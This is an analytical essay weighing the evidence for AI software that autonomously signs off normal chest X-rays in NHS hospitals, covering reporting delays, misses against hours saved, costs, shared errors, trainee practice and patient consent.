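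Faster reports may be of little benefit to patients where reports already arrive within a day or two. The best evidence for this comes from LungIMPACT, a trial of 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts. Woznitza and colleagues ran qXR on every X-ray, but it alerted staff to the abnormal ones only on randomly chosen days. A human still reported every X-ray, so the trial tested prioritisation, not autonomous reporting.

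Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. Many of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, but the median was also the same, at eight days, among scans done within two weeks. The small difference in time to a lung cancer diagnosis (44 days against 46) could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with a diagnosis from 17% faster to 16% slower. Treatment did not start sooner, and the cancers were at similar stages.

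Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Only 477 patients had a CT scan within the 72 hours that the national lung cancer pathway allows. Sign-off might also shorten the queue and get abnormal X-rays read sooner, but in these hospitals a gain of 13 hours made no measurable difference to cancer patients. The claim that freeing radiologists from normal X-rays will speed up cancer diagnosis in such hospitals needs evidence from elsewhere, because LungIMPACT found none.

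Faster reporting can lead to earlier diagnosis when the rest of the hospital can act on the report quickly. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) tested a service in which radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although only 49 patients had cancer. A hospital could use the time saved by AI sign-off to run a similar service, but it would also need available CT slots.

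Patients with normal X-rays would get their results sooner, which would help those who are anxious. A hospital can offer this and still have a radiologist read the X-rays. In a Singapore pilot described in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors at one clinic could act on the AI's normal result at once, and a radiologist's report followed by the next day. This saved the radiologists no work, but if the AI had missed something, the patient lost about a day.

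### Compared with a report weeks late

In LungIMPACT, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days when both the AI and the human report had missed the cancer, compared with 38 days when both had classified the X-ray as abnormal. The difference gives some idea of how much a miss delays diagnosis. Half of the patients in the first group waited between 91 and 227 days, though some of their cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray.

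Sign-off would put more patients in that position. For 22 cancer patients, only the human reader reported the X-ray as abnormal. If they had waited 177 days for a diagnosis instead of 50, they would have lost about 127 days each, or 2,800 days in total. To offset that, the 450 patients whose X-rays both the AI and the human reader reported as abnormal would each need a diagnosis about six days sooner.

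A hospital that already reports within two days can't cut the wait by six days, but one that takes a month perhaps can, because a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose a department receives 2,000 X-rays a week and can read 1,950. After a year it has a backlog of 2,600, and a new X-ray waits more than nine days. If software then reports 400 a week on its own, staff have 1,600 left to read. Even if these take longer to read, so that staff manage only 1,700 a week, they clear the backlog in six months.

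Adding up days in this way probably makes sign-off look better than it is, because a tumour is much less likely to become incurable in six days than in four months. The College's 2025 census cites evidence that in some settings each month's delay in cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. However, a stricter threshold might have reduced the 22.

The hospital could also clear its backlog by paying its own staff overtime or sending X-rays to an outside company, though 86% of clinical directors worry about the quality of outsourced reports and 90% about the extra work they create, such as double-checking. Or it could train more radiographers to report. The trial in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* had both a radiographer and a local radiologist report each of 8,258 X-rays. They disagreed on 1,361, and the chest specialists who reviewed these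 sided with each about equally often. Comparing the AI with a late report is therefore right only where the hospital has no realistic way to get people to read the X-rays sooner.

### Compared with no specialist report

Oxipit defends sign-off by pointing to X-rays that get no proper report. It says 33% of UK departments auto-report certain studies or leave them unreported, a figure from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Workforce Census 2024*. The figure appears in a chart of how departments handle reporting that doesn't fit into contracted hours. Oxipit is probably reading it correctly, since the *Clinical Radiology Workforce Census 2023* gives 30% for the same category.

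However, Oxipit's argument depends on the number of chest X-rays that no specialist reads, and the census doesn't include that number. Its figure is a share of departments, so one that leaves a single type of image unreported counts as much as one that leaves out thousands. The figure also covers all imaging, not just chests, and combines unreported studies with auto-reported ones, for which the system usually issues a standard note leaving the interpretation to the doctor who requested the image.

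For those X-rays, the software should be compared with the requesting doctor's own reading. Fergus Gleeson, a radiology professor in Oxford, told a congress in March that well-trained people of any profession seem to report chest X-rays equally well, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026). He worried about people using AI without proper training, exams or audit. A busy junior doctor may well miss more than good software does, and these X-rays are where the software has its best chance of making patients safer.

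Using the software on unread X-rays would not reduce radiologists' work, because they weren't reading these X-rays anyway. If a department ran 10,000 unread X-rays through software that signs off a fifth, it would get 2,000 normal reports and still have 8,000 X-rays that its radiologists have no time to read. It could loosen the threshold until few enough remained for them to read, but the miss rates measured at stricter thresholds would no longer apply.

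### A department with 100,000 X-rays a year

Studies of sign-off usually count X-rays, not minutes, so any figure for hours saved is an estimate. The example below assumes that a normal X-ray takes one minute, including opening the image, reading the request, glancing at an earlier X-ray and issuing the report. The first column uses results from the NHS silent trial, in which Storey and colleagues found that the software classified 20% of X-rays as normal, with one serious miss in 400 of these. The second uses the later figures for ChestLink in Birmingham, where the team may have defined a serious miss differently.

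| Per year, 100,000 X-rays | Silent trial rates | Birmingham rates |
|---|---|---|
| Signed off | 20,000 | 11,900 |
| Reading time saved | 333 hours | 198 hours |
| Extra serious misses | 50 | 18 |
| Reading time saved per extra miss | 6 hours 40 minutes | about 11 hours |

At the silent trial's rates, the department saves about 13 hours of reading for each serious finding missed if a normal X-ray takes two minutes to read, and a little over three hours if it takes 30 seconds. The count of 50 misses is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 34 to 71.

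Radiologists would also miss serious findings in those 20,000 X-rays, but sign-off would add 50 misses to theirs. The silent trial's rate counts only findings that a radiologist had reported, so the 50 do not include any that radiologists would miss. The software misses those too, because it called the X-rays normal. If there are 20 such findings, patients have 20 serious misses with human reading and 70 with sign-off. If there are 42, based on the rate that double reading found in Dutch normal reports, the totals are 42 and 92.

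Sign-off could make up for this only if radiologists read the other 80,000 X-rays better. Suppose they now miss something serious in 0.5% of them, or 400. They would have to catch one in eight of those. The 333 hours would give them 15 more seconds per X-ray, which might be enough, but then the department would save no time. The software may also point out findings that radiologists overlook, but a hospital can get that benefit by using the software as a second reader, without letting it sign off any X-rays.

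The 333 hours saved are modest, about 40% of one full-time consultant's annual reporting time. A full-time consultant works perhaps 1,700 hours a year and, according to the 2025 census, spends 48% of that time reporting. If the person responsible for monitoring the software spends one day a week on it, that takes 340 hours a year, which cancels the saving.

The financial case looks no stronger. The Royal College of Radiologists equates the £362 million that the NHS spent on extra reporting in 2025 with 3,033 consultant salaries, or about £119,000 each. At that rate, the 333 hours saved are worth £23,000, or 23p for each X-ray the software processes. A department that pays an outside company to report its X-rays would save more. At an invented price of £4 per X-ray, sending out 20,000 fewer would save £80,000, or 80p for each one the software processes.

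There is little evidence on what the software costs in practice. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish hospital where the cost per chest X-ray rose by £3.59 after it introduced AI. The hospital also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their tests, so the software accounts for an unknown part of the increase, though even a tenth of it would be more than 23p.

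Experience with other AI products is a further reason not to assume that sign-off will save work. In the 2025 census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. In those departments, 13% of clinical directors said AI had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased. Supporters of sign-off can fairly answer that these products give radiologists more to look at, while sign-off takes the image off their list.

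### The same errors everywhere

If every hospital buys the same product, its blind spot puts patients across the country at risk, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only their own patients. England takes about seven million chest X-rays a year. At the silent trial's rates, software would sign off 1.4 million of them, with 3,500 extra serious misses. This would save about 23,000 hours, equal to the reporting time of 29 consultants. The service is short of more than 2,300 consultants.

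Errors spread across many hospitals are also hard to notice. Suppose the software signs off 35% of healthy chests and can't tell them from chests with a disease that appears in 1 of 10,000 X-rays. At a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, it would wrongly clear three or four patients with the disease each year, and staff might put these misses down to bad luck. Nationally, it would wrongly clear about 245 a year.

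A counterargument is that shared errors are also easier to correct. A vendor can fix a product for all its customers, whereas nobody can retrain every radiologist at once. Hospitals that pool their audits could also spot a pattern that none would see alone. This is a good argument for a national audit but a weak one for going ahead without it. Gleeson told the same congress that developers' own monitoring of products already on the market did not work well.

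### Training radiologists

Trainees learn what disease looks like partly by seeing hundreds of healthy chests. At the congress, Annemiek Snoeckx, who chairs radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, described two fears about AI in general: that radiologists will stop looking carefully because they trust the tool, and that trainees will never learn to recognise patterns themselves. She also saw a possible benefit in radiologists spending less time on normal X-rays and more on abnormal ones. She thought the outcome depended on how departments introduce AI and teach with it.

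At present levels of sign-off, the loss of practice looks manageable. Software that signs off 35% of normal X-rays leaves trainees the other 65%, and a department can add some of the signed-off ones to trainees' lists. But the software removes the clearest normals, which beginners need most. Outsourcing may already have a similar effect, because it tends to take the simpler scans, and 55% of clinical directors worry that it reduces training opportunities. In the longer term, a hospital that has to switch the software off may not have enough people left who can read chest X-rays quickly.

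### Consent and public support

Polling for the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI in the NHS* found that 80% of the public supported using AI in radiology "in some way". That includes software that only assists a radiologist, so the result doesn't show support for reports that no human has checked. Only 46% had heard of AI being used in the NHS, and respondents strongly favoured doctors leading its use.

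LungIMPACT gives limited evidence of how patients respond to AI in practice. The researchers did not ask patients for individual consent, but notices in the X-ray departments explained that a study was using AI and how to opt out. One person opted out, which may mean that almost nobody minded or that few people read the notices. Either way, a human would check the AI's results, so this was not a test of whether patients accept autonomous reporting.

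Patients can reasonably assume that a trained person will look at their X-ray, even though they don't choose who reads it and nobody asks them before sending it to an outside company. If that stops being true, the hospital should tell them before the X-ray, and the report should state that software wrote it, so that the GP knows too. Patients should also be able to ask for a human reader. If 5% did so, the software would sign off 1,000 fewer X-rays a year in the example department, which would add about 17 hours of reading. That extra reading time is not a good reason to refuse them.
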